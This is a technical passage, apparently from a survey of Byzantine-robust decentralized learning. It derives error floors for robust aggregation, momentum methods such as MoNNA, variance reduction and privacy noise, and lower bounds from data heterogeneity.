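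s_{t+1} ≤ √α [ (1 + ηL) s_t + η√(σ² + ζ²) ].

Suppose α < 1 and the steps are small enough that √α(1 + ηL) < 1. Then the spread stops growing at the level where aggregation removes as much in each round as the gradient step adds. For small η, the spread just before aggregation is at most about η√(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − √α). Since 1 − α is at most 2(1 − √α), squaring gives

D_{t+½} ≤ 4η²(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)².

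For example, let σ² + ζ² = 1, α = 0.25 and η = 0.1, and ignore the small term ηL. Aggregation halves the spread in each round. Just before aggregation, the spread is 0.1 in the first round, 0.15 in the second and 0.175 in the third, and it approaches 0.2. With η = 0.01, these spreads are ten times smaller but take the same number of rounds to settle.

### Why smaller steps do not remove the floor

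At the settled level, the attackers can shift the honest average in every round by up to √λ times the spread. To compare this shift with the progress of training, write the movement of the honest average as a gradient step with an error:

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − η( ḡ(t) + r(t) ),

where ḡ(t) is the average of the honest stochastic gradients and r(t) is the attackers' shift divided by η. The squared shift is at most λD_{t+½}, so

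E‖r(t)‖² ≤ λD_{t+½}/η² ≤ 4λ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)².

The step size cancels, so the attackers' influence amounts to a bias in the gradient whose size does not depend on η. In the example, with λ = 0.25, the attackers can move the average by 0.1 per round when η = 0.1 and by 0.01 when η = 0.01. The honest agents' progress per round is also ten times smaller at the lower step size, so the attackers' share of the movement stays the same.

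The bias becomes a floor through the accounting argument from the first section. If the gradients are exact, the agents' models are close together and η ≤ 1/L, smoothness gives

f(x̄(t+1)) ≤ f(x̄(t)) − (η/2)‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² + (η/2)‖r(t)‖².

The loss is certain to fall only while the gradient is longer than the bias. Adding up T steps, with F₀ again for the initial loss minus the lowest possible one, leaves

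(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² ≤ 2F₀/(ηT) + (1/T) Σ_t ‖r(t)‖².

The last term is the error floor. With stochastic gradients there are two more sources of error, and Farhadkhani and colleagues keep track of all three in a lemma. For η ≤ 1/(2L), they prove that one round changes the expected loss at x̄(t) by at most

−(η/4) E‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² + Lησ²·η/|H| + (ηL²/2) D_t + (5λ/η) D_{t+½}.

Dividing by η/4 shows what each source adds to the bound on the squared gradient norm:

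| Source of error | Contribution | Effect of a ten times smaller η |
|---|---|---|
| Noise left in the average gradient | 4Lησ² / (number of honest agents) | 10 times smaller |
| Gradients computed at different models | 2L²D_t | about 100 times smaller |
| Attackers' shift of the average | 20λD_{t+½}/η² | none |

Taking smaller steps for longer can make the errors that honest agents cause as small as desired, but the attackers' contribution remains. It contains σ² as well as ζ² because the attackers see each round's noisy models and can use the extra spread to push in the same direction every time. This prevents the effect of the noise from averaging out over time, as it normally would.

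### The bias on a parabola

The effect is easy to see for f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x and whose minimum is at 0. With a constant bias b, a training step is

x ← x − η(x + b).

The model converges to x = −b, where the true gradient and the bias cancel, so the squared gradient there is b². Each step multiplies the distance from −b by 1 − η, so the step size affects only how fast the model converges. With b = 0.2 and a start at x = 4, the model comes within 0.01 of −0.2 after about 60 steps for η = 0.1 and about 600 steps for η = 0.01. In both cases the squared gradient ends up near 0.04.

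Decreasing the step size during training does not help. If the step sizes add up to infinity, the model still ends at −b, and if they add up to a finite number, it stops before reaching −b. Random errors with mean zero and the same squared size instead leave a mean squared gradient of 0.04η/(2 − η), which is about 0.002 for η = 0.1 and 0.0002 for η = 0.01.

Training with the bias is the same as training without it on the altered loss x²/2 + bx. Ruan and colleagues use this idea for training with a server. In one of their lower-bound proofs, SGD converges in expectation to the minimum of such an altered loss.

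A single attacker can produce this bias against a robust rule. One example is a complete network of ten honest agents and one attacker, with all weights equal to 1. The honest agents use the clipping rule CS₊ with averaging step size 1/10, and there is no gradient noise. Five honest agents have the loss ½(x − 1)² and five have ½(x + 1)², so the average loss is x²/2 plus a constant, and ζ² = 1.

Suppose all honest agents hold the same x. After a gradient step, the two groups are 2η apart. The attacker sends every honest agent a model that lies 2η below that agent's own. This is no farther away than the other group, so CS₊ clips nothing. The honest messages alone would bring all ten agents to their average, and the attacker's message lowers each result by a further 2η/10. The agents agree exactly after every round, but their common model follows

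x ← x − η(x + 0.2).

They settle at −0.2 whatever the step size, and none of them sees any disagreement that would reveal the problem.

The general argument allows for much more damage than this attack causes. For this network, the theorem of Gaucher and colleagues gives α = λ = 0.4, and the bound on the squared bias, before the simplification to (1 − α)², is 0.4/(1 − √0.4)², or about 3. The attack achieves 0.04. It moves the average by much less than λ = 0.4 permits and leaves no disagreement for later rounds, whereas the bound assumes the worst α and λ in every round. A stronger attack may do more damage, but the bound does not show that any attack reaches 3.

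### The proposition of Farhadkhani and colleagues

Proposition 1 of Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) is the formal version of the argument. It assumes smoothness, bounded gradient noise, bounded heterogeneity and an aggregation step that satisfies (α, λ)-reduction with α < 1. Each honest agent i returns a model x̂_i that it picks at random from those it held during training. Then for a suitable step size, which stays constant during training,

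E‖∇f(x̂_i)‖² = O( √(σ²/(nT)) + λ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)² ).

The appendix gives the constants. The floor is

720 · λ(1 + α)/(1 − α)² · (3σ² + ζ²),

compared with a factor of 4 in the short derivation above. The larger number pays for a complete proof, including the random correlations between noise and attack, and for a guarantee at every agent's own model instead of the average model. To get from the average to an individual agent, the proof bounds one agent's squared distance from the average by the sum over all agents. This introduces a factor of n, but only in a term that falls like 1/T.

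If there are no attackers and every agent hears from every other, plain averaging has α = λ = 0 and the bound reduces to the usual rate. On a sparse network without attackers, α is positive because one round does not bring full agreement, but a doubly stochastic mixing matrix leaves the average unchanged, so λ = 0 and there is still no floor. Disagreement creates a floor only when aggregation also changes the average.

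The constant α also restricts the step size. The proposition requires

η ≤ (1 − α)/(6L√(1 + α)).

When models drift apart, the agents compute gradients at different points, so their gradients differ more, which drives the models further apart. Aggregation has to remove disagreement faster than this feedback loop creates it. If α is close to 1, only very small steps are safe, so training takes longer to approach its error floor, which is already high.

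With this proposition, anyone who proves an α and a λ for a new aggregation rule can obtain the error floor without analysing SGD again. Gaucher and colleagues do this for sparse networks, where they add momentum to reduce the effect of the noise. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) relies on the same condition, that α be below 1 and λ finite. This condition guarantees only that some finite floor exists. For example, a rule with α = 0.99 and λ = 5 meets it, but its factor λ/(1 − α)² is 50,000.

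### Estimation, mixing and consensus errors

Wu and colleagues derive a floor from the contraction constant c_W and the virtual mixing matrix W. Their Theorem 1 compares the actual movement of the honest average with a gradient step at the average model. The proof splits the squared difference between the two into three parts:

- Agents compute gradients at their own models. This contributes at most L²D_t.
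- W may not be doubly stochastic, in which case even perfect aggregation moves the average. This contributes at most χ²D_{t+½}/η², where χ² is the mean squared difference between the column sums of W and 1.
- Attackers pull each agent's output away from its virtual average. This contributes at most 4c_W²|H| D_{t+½}/η².

The last two parts contain the same division by η² as before, so they survive when η goes to zero. With step sizes of order √(|H|/(σ²T)), the resulting floor is of order

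(c_W²|H| + χ²) · ( (σ²/|H|) Σ_t D_t + σ² + ζ² ),

where the sum runs over the whole of training and ζ² is now Wu and colleagues' limit on the largest squared deviation. They call c_W²|H| the estimation error, χ² the mixing error and Σ_t D_t the consensus error. Training with a server involves only the estimation error.

The mixing error can be nonzero even without Byzantine agents. In the previous section's chain of three agents with equal weights, the column sums of W are 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6, so χ² = 1/18. The targets are 0, 12 and 0, so the largest squared deviation is 64. The theorem's constant for this part is 96, so the mixing error adds 96 × 64/18, or about 341, to the floor. The agents actually approach 36/7, where the squared gradient is about 1.3, instead of 4, the average of the targets. The mixing error is therefore a real cause of error, but the theorem's bound on it is far too large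 here.

c_W and χ² also appear in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), which studies how well the trained models perform on unseen data. There too, a doubly stochastic W removes the extra error that χ² measures.

Theorem 1 gives a finite floor only if the consensus error is finite, which the theorem itself does not establish. When the median deadlocks two groups of agents, D_t stays constant, its sum grows without limit and the bound becomes empty. Theorem 2 shows that this cannot happen under the condition for agreement from the previous section, with p again the squared version of the spectral gap:

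c_W < p/(8√|H|).

The virtual averaging removes at least a fraction p of the consensus distance in each round, and the attackers can undo up to 8c_W√|H| of this. What remains, ω = p − 8c_W√|H|, has to be positive. The theorem then gives

D_t ≤ η² Δ(σ² + ζ²), with Δ = 12(1 − ω)/ω³.

Since η² falls like 1/T, the sum of the D_t over T steps stays finite. Putting the two theorems together, the floor is of order

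(c_W²|H| + χ²)(1 + Δ)(σ² + ζ²).

For rules with a doubly stochastic W that meet the condition, Wu and colleagues summarise this as an error of order σ² + ζ², the same order as with a server. The summary treats Δ as a constant. The condition keeps c_W²|H| below p²/64, but Δ grows without limit as c_W approaches the maximum this allows. On a complete network, where p = 1, Δ is 48 when c_W is half the maximum and 576 when it is three quarters of it. With the constants from Theorem 1, the corresponding error floors are about 7 and 183 times σ² + ζ².

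Part of this growth comes from the proof. The proof of Theorem 2 shows that a rule with a doubly stochastic W satisfies (α, λ)-reduction with α = 1 − ω and λ = 4c_W²|H|. Proposition 1 of Farhadkhani and colleagues then gives a floor of order c_W²|H|(σ² + ζ²)/ω², whereas Wu and colleagues have ω³ in the denominator. The powers differ because Wu and colleagues allow the gradient step to multiply the existing disagreement by 1 + ω, so a full round multiplies the consensus distance by (1 − ω)(1 + ω) = 1 − ω². With ω = 0.1, their proof uses a reduction of only 1% per round, although aggregation removes 10%. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow a smaller increase in the gradient step, which preserves about half of the reduction from aggregation.

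### What an order of f/n can hide

With f attackers among n agents and n ≥ 11f, the constants for NNA are α = 9.88f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f). Farhadkhani and colleagues treat 1/(1 − α)² as a constant because α is at most 0.988 in this range, and so obtain a floor of order (f/n)(σ² + ζ²). The order is correct, but it omits the factor 1/(1 − α)², which reaches about 6,900 when n = 11f.

For n = 100, the largest number of attackers that the condition permits is nine:

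| Attackers | α | λ | λ/(1 − α)² | Floor with all constants, as a multiple of 3σ² + ζ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 2,250 |
| 9 | 0.977 | 0.89 | 1,700 | 2.4 million |

Going from one attacker to nine multiplies f/n by nine and the factor λ/(1 − α)² by about 15,000, mostly because the denominator shrinks. With nine attackers, a round of averaging is guaranteed to remove only 2.3% of the consensus distance, so the bound has to allow for disagreement built up over many rounds.

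The order f/n describes the bound well only when attackers are very rare. With one attacker among 1,000 agents, the factor is 0.0092, close to 9f/n. If one agent in eleven is an attacker, the factor is 6,250, and adding agents in the same proportion does not reduce it.

The floor in Proposition 1 also compares poorly with training alone, whose error is of order ζ². Even without the noise term, it falls below ζ² only if there are about 6,500 honest agents per attacker. For the networks in the table, the proposition proves that NNA withstands the attack but not that the agents benefit from cooperating.

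These figures are a poor guide to how NNA performs, because they depend heavily on details of the proof. If the constant 9.88 were 9, the factor for nine attackers would drop from 1,700 to 74. Farhadkhani and colleagues also analyse several rounds of averaging per gradient step. With nine attackers, four rounds are enough to bring α down to 0.2. The bound on λ rises to about 127, because the attackers can move the average in each round, and the factor is then about 200.

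The constants of Gaucher and colleagues improve the result much more. For NNA with all messages on time, α = λ = 8f/(n − f), and the factors for one, five and nine attackers are 0.10, 1.3 and 18. For CS₊, α = λ = 4f/(n − f), and the factors are 0.04, 0.34 and 1.1. Some of the gap between 1,700 and 18 arises because Farhadkhani and colleagues treat a harder setting, where honest messages may arrive too late to count, and the rest comes from their looser analysis. All of these floors are O(f/n).

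## How gradient noise enters the floor and how to remove it

The floors derived so far contain σ² as well as ζ² because gradient noise spreads the honest models apart, and a robust rule has to accept any message that is no more of an outlier than an honest one.

Gradient noise can create an error floor even when all honest agents have the same loss. In the previous section's network of ten honest agents and one attacker, still using the clipping rule CS₊, suppose every honest agent has the loss x²/2, so that ζ² = 0. Each agent's stochastic gradient is x + 1 or x − 1, depending on its own coin toss, so σ² = 1. After a gradient step from a common model, the honest models again form two groups 2η apart, and the attacker again sends each agent a model 2η below that agent's own. CS₊ blocks this attack only when all ten coins agree, which happens on average in one round out of 512. In every other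 round, the attacker lowers the average by an extra 0.2η. The coin tosses cancel out over time, but the attacker always pushes in the same direction, so the agents settle around −0.2. The squared gradient there is 0.04, the same as when their data differed.

Larger batches reduce the spread but require more gradient computations. LEARN, an earlier method that enlarges its batches during training, needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ gradients per agent to reach accuracy ε, according to Farhadkhani and colleagues. Their own method, which uses momentum, needs on the order of 1/ε².

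### Lower bounds for algorithms without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some of this damage is unavoidable for a large class of algorithms. They study a server whose honest workers all have the same data. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles, separately in each round, which worker sent which gradient. Any method that uses only the current round's messages has this property, including SGD with the median, the geometric median or Krum. If a fraction δ of the n workers is Byzantine and δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), then for every permutation-invariant algorithm there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

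δσ²/μ.

Two one-dimensional problems show where this order comes from. In problem A, the loss is μx²/2, honest workers compute the exact gradient μx, and the attackers report μx − σ/√δ. In problem B, every worker is honest and the loss is μx²/2 − √δσx. Each worker's stochastic gradient is μx with probability 1 − δ and μx − σ/√δ with probability δ, which is unbiased and has variance below σ². In both problems the server receives about δn copies of μx − σ/√δ and (1 − δ)n copies of μx, so it cannot tell the problems apart. The minimum is at 0 in A and at √δσ/μ in B, so in at least one of them the server's output has excess loss at least δσ²/(8μ) and squared gradient at least δσ²/4. The theorem needs a large δn because the number of workers reporting μx − σ/√δ varies from round to round in B, and A must have enough attackers to imitate this variation.

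A server that keeps records can tell the two problems apart, because the odd values always come from the same workers in A but from different workers each time in B. Records no longer help if the attackers can take over different workers in each round, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm.

Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a second lower bound for the server setting, which depends on the quality of the aggregation rule instead of the number of attackers. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. For plain SGD, their upper bound has a floor of order κ(σ² + ζ²). Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the noise term is necessary. For any κ, there is an aggregation rule with that coefficient and a smooth problem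 satisfying the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on which plain SGD ends with an expected squared gradient norm of at least order κσ², even with no heterogeneity among the honest workers. Both bounds carry an extra factor under the paper's weaker heterogeneity condition.

The proof uses an aggregation rule built to make as large an error as κ allows. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can prove a smaller floor from κ alone, but not that a particular rule, such as the median, has an error that large. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues covers the median, but it is weaker when κ is much larger than the fraction of attackers.

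Neither result carries over directly to a network, because a network agent knows that its own gradients are honest. If all agents have the same data, an agent can reach a stationary point while ignoring its neighbours. The noise floor in the coin-toss example arises because the agents cooperate without memory, and they would do better in the long run if they did not cooperate.

### What momentum changes

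With local momentum, an agent moves along a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_i(t) = β m_i(t−1) + (1 − β) g_i(t),

x_i(t+½) = x_i(t) − η m_i(t).

The number β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so the average reaches back over roughly 1/(1 − β) rounds. Noise is independent from round to round, and adding up the squared weights shows that its variance in m_i falls from σ² to

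σ² (1 − β)/(1 + β).

For β = 0.99 this is σ²/199, so the noise spreads the honest updates about 14 times less than before. Averaging doesn't shrink an attacker's push, because it has the same direction every time. In the coin-toss example without momentum, a push as large as the coin's effect passes for an honest message. With momentum, the running averages typically differ by about 0.1, so the same push is an outlier and CS₊ clips it.

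Momentum does not help against heterogeneity. If half of the agents always have the gradient x − 1 and the other half x + 1, averaging over time leaves the two groups' gradients just as far apart.

The calculation is simplest with a server, because all agents then compute gradients at the same model. In this case, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) bounds the mean squared spread of the honest momenta in each round by β times its previous value, plus (1 − β) times the spread of the true gradients, plus (1 − β)²σ². The spread of the momenta therefore settles at no more than ζ² + (1 − β)σ². As β approaches 1, the noise term vanishes and ζ² remains.

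For identical data and a server, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum with a suitable robust rule reaches a squared gradient norm of order

√( (σ²/T)(1/n + δ) ),

which goes to zero. Noise still makes training slower. A single worker training alone achieves about √(σ²/T), so 100 workers with 10% attackers need about a ninth as many steps as one worker, instead of a hundredth.

### Models and momenta that drift apart together

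On a network, disagreement between models creates more disagreement, because agents that hold different models compute different gradients. Without momentum, this effect depends only on the current disagreement, but with momentum, the running averages retain past disagreement and continue to separate the models even after an aggregation step has brought them together.

A short calculation shows when the loop stays under control. Let D be the largest expected consensus distance during training and M the largest mean squared distance of the honest momenta from their average. Each momentum is a weighted average of past gradients, so

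√M ≤ σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)) + ζ + L√D.

The aggregation step multiplies the consensus distance by at most α. With q = √α/(1 − √α), this gives

√D ≤ qη√M.

If qηL < 1, substituting one inequality into the other bounds both quantities:

√D ≤ qη( σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)) + ζ ) / (1 − qηL).

For α = 0.25, q is 1 and the step size must stay below 1/L. For α = 0.988, the worst value in the NNA guarantee, q is about 165. The step-size condition is the same as without momentum, so the feedback through old gradients does not by itself require smaller steps. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a version of this bound under a stricter condition, which requires steps below about 1/(607L) when α = 0.988. In their version, too, the noise enters only through σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

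### MoNNA and its potential function

The method of Farhadkhani and colleagues, MoNNA, combines momentum with nearest-neighbour averaging. A β close to 1 suppresses the noise, but it also makes the momentum out of date, since it contains gradients from models that the agents have left behind. Let e(t) be the difference between the average honest momentum and the average of the honest agents' true gradients at their current models. When e(t) is large, a step can increase the loss, so the usual argument that the loss falls in every round breaks down. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead track a potential function that includes this error:

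V(t) = E[ f(x̄(t)) − f_min + ‖e(t)‖²/(4L) ].

In one round, the outdated momentum can raise the loss by at most (3η/2)‖e(t)‖². At the same time, new gradients replace old ones, and e(t) shrinks. The proof sets

1 − β² = 12ηL,

which makes the second part of V fall by about 3η‖e(t)‖², enough to pay for the rise in the loss and for some smaller terms. What is left is

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ −(η/4) E‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² + C + 36η²Lσ²/|H|.

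C combines the effects of the attackers and of disagreement between the agents. It is at most a constant times ηζ² plus another constant times ησ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). Without momentum, the σ² term would be proportional to η, so dividing by η/4 would leave a floor, as in the previous section. With this choice of β, (1 − β)/(1 + β) is at most 12ηL, so the σ² term is at most proportional to η² and, after the division, disappears as η goes to zero.

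In long runs, the step size in the theorem falls like 1/√T, so β approaches 1 and the number of rounds the running average covers grows like √T. For η = 0.001/L, β is about 0.994 and the average covers about 170 rounds.

Theorem 1 of Farhadkhani and colleagues bounds the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen past model of any honest agent. For n ≥ 11f, with f the number of attackers, their Corollary 1 simplifies it to

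O( √( (σ²/T)·(1 + f)/n ) + (f/n) ζ² ).

The heterogeneity floor has the smallest possible order (see the next section). To reach a given accuracy above the floor, each agent needs 1 + f times as many gradients as it would without attackers, and Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that this overhead is unavoidable. With up to almost n/5 attackers, the overhead grows like (1 + f)².

The full constant in front of ζ² is larger than in their proposition for plain SGD. For 100 agents:

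| Attackers | Floor without momentum | Floor of MoNNA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 (3σ² + ζ²) | 134 ζ² |
| 5 | 2,250 (3σ² + ζ²) | 5,500 ζ² |
| 9 | 2.4 million (3σ² + ζ²) | 8.8 million ζ² |

The bound for MoNNA is therefore the lower of the two only if σ² exceeds about 0.17 ζ² with one attacker, or about 0.88 ζ² with nine. The increase comes from the proof, since momentum averages away noise without widening the differences between the agents' true gradients.

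Another weakness of the constant is that part of it depends only on α, so it would stay positive even if λ were zero and nobody could move the honest average. Taken literally, the formula would give a sparse network an error floor even without attackers. This is not a problem for NNA on a complete network, because α is of order f/n there, but it makes the theorem a poor model for networks where α is close to 1.

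### Theorem III for ClippedGossip

He and colleagues (2022) analyse momentum on general networks. Their Theorem III gives the number of steps after which the squared gradient at the average model, averaged over time, is at most the floor plus ε. In the main text, the leading term reads

(σ²/(nε²)) (1/n + δ_max).

This cannot be right. Without attackers it would be σ²/(n²ε²), which beats the rate σ²/(nε²) that the paper itself calls optimal. A table in the same paper, for complete networks, has (σ²/ε²)(1/n + δ_max) instead, without the extra 1/n. The detailed theorem in the appendix settles the matter. Solved for the number of steps, and leaving out constants and the dependence on L and the initial loss, it gives

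(σ²/ε²)(1/n + δ_max/γ²) + ζ/(γε^(3/2)) + σ^(2/3)/(γ^(2/3)ε^(4/3)) + 1/(γε),

with a floor of order δ_max ζ²/γ².

The difference is large on a sparse network. With 100 agents, δ_max = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the bracket in the leading term is 0.11, while the expression in the main text gives 0.00011.

Each term has a separate cause:

- In the leading term, 1/n is the noise left after honest agents average their gradients. The part δ_max/γ² is the noise that attackers can exploit. Momentum has moved it out of the floor, but a poorly connected network still magnifies it.
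- The term with ζ comes from honest agents with different data drifting apart between rounds of averaging. It also appears in the attacker-free rate of Koloskova and colleagues.
- The third term is the drift caused by noise. Koloskova and colleagues have σ/(√γ ε^(3/2)) here, which is larger when ε is small.
- The last term reflects the limit on the step size, which must not exceed γ/(40L).

Theorem III also shows that the agents come to agree. The bound on the consensus distance decreases as ζ²/(γ²T) because the step size shrinks as T grows.

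The constants in the proof limit the guarantee to few attackers. The proof requires the weight δ_max to be at most γ²/10,240, which is about 0.001% for γ = 0.35. The floor in the appendix is 32,000 δ_max ζ²/γ², or about 3ζ² at the largest permitted δ_max. This is worse than the level ζ² that an agent can reach by training alone. He and colleagues note that better constants in several inequalities would relax the requirement, and they report good results with a sixth of the agents Byzantine.

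### Variance reduction and its limits

If each agent has a fixed set of J training examples, it can remove sampling noise more directly. Peng, Li and Ling (2023) do this with two methods, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG, in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*.

In BRAVO-SAGA, an agent stores the most recent gradient it has computed for each example. In each round, it picks an example j at random and computes

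g = (new gradient for j) − (stored gradient for j) + (average of all stored gradients).

The agent then replaces the stored gradient for j with the new one. On average, the corrected gradient g equals the exact gradient over all J examples. If example j has the loss ½(x − z_j)², subtracting the stored gradient from the new one cancels the target z_j. Once the model stops changing, the stored gradients match the current ones, and g equals the exact gradient whichever example the agent picked.

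For 10,000 examples and a million parameters, the table contains ten billion numbers. BRAVO-LSVRG avoids the table by storing a single reference model, which each agent replaces with its current model with probability 1/J per round. Each time it does so, the agent must compute a full gradient over its data, so the method uses less memory but more computation.

Both methods combine the corrected gradients with an unusual form of communication. Instead of averaging models, the agents add a penalty ν‖x_i − x_j‖₁ for each pair of linked agents, where ν sets its strength and the norm adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates. The update becomes

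x_i ← x_i − η( g_i + ν Σ_j sign(x_i − x_j) ).

In each coordinate, a neighbour can contribute −ν, 0 or ν, however extreme its message.

The attackers' influence is therefore independent of the noise, but it doesn't shrink when the honest agents agree. Suppose all honest agents have the same data, no noise and b Byzantine neighbours each. The attackers can push every model by bν in each of d coordinates, so the agents can settle where the squared gradient norm is db²ν². A smaller ν would reduce this error, but the penalty must be strong enough to keep agents with different local losses in agreement. An agent with h honest neighbours can agree with them only if hν is at least as large as its own gradient in every coordinate.

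In this setting, variance reduction mainly improves speed. Peng and colleagues explain that an earlier method for the penalised problem already reaches an error of the best possible order with a decreasing step size, but converges slowly. With a constant step size it converges fast, but gradient noise increases its error. The BRAVO methods reach the lower error at the fast rate, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The order of this error is the best possible only for subgradient methods on this penalised problem, so other ways of combining models may have a lower floor.

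The fast rate also depends on strong convexity, which neural networks lack. Karimireddy and colleagues analyse non-convex losses, but with a server and identical data. They correct each momentum for the change in the model since the previous round, which improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3) and leaves no floor. Neither result covers non-convex training over a network whose agents hold different data.

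### Noise added for privacy

Agents sometimes add noise deliberately, because the models they send can reveal their training data. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single example from an agent's messages. The standard method clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance s² to every coordinate of the batch gradient. For a model with d parameters, the added noise increases the gradient variance from σ² to σ² + ds².

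If s stayed fixed, momentum would remove the effect of this noise in long runs. But every round reveals a little more about the data. To keep the total within a privacy budget ε_p over T rounds, an agent with N examples needs, up to a constant,

s² = C² T log(1/p) / (N² ε_p²),

where p is a small probability with which the guarantee may fail. Smaller values of ε_p mean stronger privacy. Inserting this into Corollary 1 for MoNNA cancels T, and the noise term becomes

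(C/(N ε_p)) √( d log(1/p) (1 + f)/n ).

Noise therefore creates a floor again, even without attackers, and f attackers multiply that floor by √(1 + f). With C = 1, N = 10,000, ε_p = 1, p = 10⁻⁵, 100 agents and 100,000 parameters, the floor term is about 0.011 without attackers and 0.034 with nine, leaving out the theorem's constants. With ten million parameters, both values are ten times larger. More data per agent lowers the floor, but adding agents hardly lowers it if the proportion of attackers stays the same.

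Plain SGD does worse because its floor contains (f/n)ds², and s² grows with T, so beyond some point each additional round worsens the bound. Variance reduction does not help either, because it corrects only for the noise from sampling training examples, while the privacy noise is new in every round.

These formulas assume that every example's gradient has norm at most C. Otherwise, clipping biases the gradients, which can add error even without attackers. A privacy guarantee is also only meaningful against attackers weaker than those in the usual threat model, who already know the honest agents' data.

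## How differences between agents' data set the error floor

Momentum and large batches can remove gradient noise from the error floor, but no algorithm can remove the part that comes from differences between the agents' data. Suppose twenty hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and two of them keep sending updates that disagree with the rest. Those two may treat unusual patients, in which case the model should take their data into account, or an attacker may control them, in which case it should not. The other hospitals cannot tell which is true from the messages alone. With f attackers among n agents, the resulting error is at least of order (f/n)ζ².

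### Two problems with the same messages

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove this with two quadratic losses. Let δ = f/n. Ordinary agents have the loss μx²/2, and a fraction δ of the agents appear to have the loss μx²/2 − (ζ/√δ)x. There are two ways to explain what the agents send:

- In problem A, the unusual agents are Byzantine and only pretend to have their loss. The true objective is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0.
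- In problem B, every agent is honest. The objective is μx²/2 − √δ ζx, with its minimum at √δ ζ/μ. The heterogeneity is (1 − δ)ζ², which is within the limit.

The messages are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model x in both problems. The gradient there is μx in problem A and μx − √δ ζ in problem B. These differ by √δ ζ, so at least one of them is half that long or longer, and its square is at least

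δζ²/4 = (f/n) ζ²/4.

With 20 agents, two of them unusual, and ζ = μ = 1, the two minima are at 0 and about 0.32. The best compromise is halfway between them, where the squared gradient is 0.025 in both problems. The excess loss is at least δζ²/(8μ). The paper mistakenly has 4μ in the denominator, but this doesn't change the order of the bound.

Unlike in the previous section's noise lower bound, records of past messages do not help tell the two problems apart here, because the unusual agents send the same kind of gradient in every round of both. Exact gradients and longer training do not help either.

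The proof does leave one loophole. Problem B has no attackers, so an algorithm that knew their exact number could tell the problems apart. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, close it with a construction that has f attackers in both cases. In its simplest form, f agents report the loss ½(x − z)² and all the others report ½x². Either the f agents with target z are Byzantine, or f of the others are. The honest agents' average target is 0 in the first case and fz/(n − f) in the second. With z as large as the heterogeneity limit permits, the squared gradient is at least

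¼ · f/(n − 2f) · ζ²

in one of the two cases. For 4 attackers among 20 agents this is ζ²/12, compared with ζ²/20 from the earlier argument. It grows without limit as the attackers approach half of all agents.

Attackers can exploit the same ambiguity in practice. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all Byzantine agents copy the messages of one honest agent. No filter can single out the copies, and they give that agent's data too much influence. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, sorted by digit across 25 agents, 5 of them Byzantine, the coordinate-wise median reached 64% accuracy under this attack and Krum 37%, while the plain average reached 93%. The copies raise the honest agent's share of the average from 1/25 to 6/25, which does limited harm. The median and Krum do worse because they give too little weight to digits that few agents hold.

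The same paper proposes a remedy called bucketing, in which the server shuffles the messages, averages them in small groups of s and applies a robust rule to the averages. This divides the squared differences between honest inputs by about s, but increases the attackers' share of the inputs by up to the same factor. With bucketing and momentum, Krum and the geometric median reach a floor of order (f/n)ζ². The lower bound therefore has the right order when there is a server and the limit ζ² is uniform.

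### What the limit on heterogeneity assumes

Papers in this field bound heterogeneity in different ways, and the same symbol can stand for conditions of very different strength. The strictest version bounds every honest agent's deviation separately: ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² for all i and all x. Wu and colleagues use it for networks, and *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) uses it for systems with a central server. Most other papers, including those of He and colleagues and Farhadkhani and colleagues, bound only the mean squared deviation over the honest agents. For example, if 99 of 100 honest agents have the loss ½x² and one has ½(x − 10)², the mean squared deviation is about 1 and the largest squared deviation is about 98.

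Both versions require a single finite bound that holds at every x, and least-squares regression can violate this. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest agents that hold one data point each. Agent 1 has input 1 and output 0, so its loss is ½x² and its gradient is x. Agent 2 has input 0 and output 1, so its loss is ½ for every x and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is x/2, and the mean squared deviation from it is x²/4. This grows without limit as x grows, so no finite ζ² holds at every x.

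The difference between agents' gradients can grow without bound when their losses have different curvature. In one-dimensional regression, agent i's gradient has the form a_i x − c_i, where a_i is the mean square of its inputs. The difference between two agents' gradients therefore contains the term (a_i − a_j)x, which grows with x unless a_i = a_j. The losses ½(x − z_i)² in the earlier examples have equal curvature, so a single ζ² was enough for them. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* assumes strong convexity and a uniform mean bound. Quadratic losses can meet both conditions only if all honest agents have the same curvature.

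(G, B)-dissimilarity removes this restriction by letting the spread grow with the average gradient:

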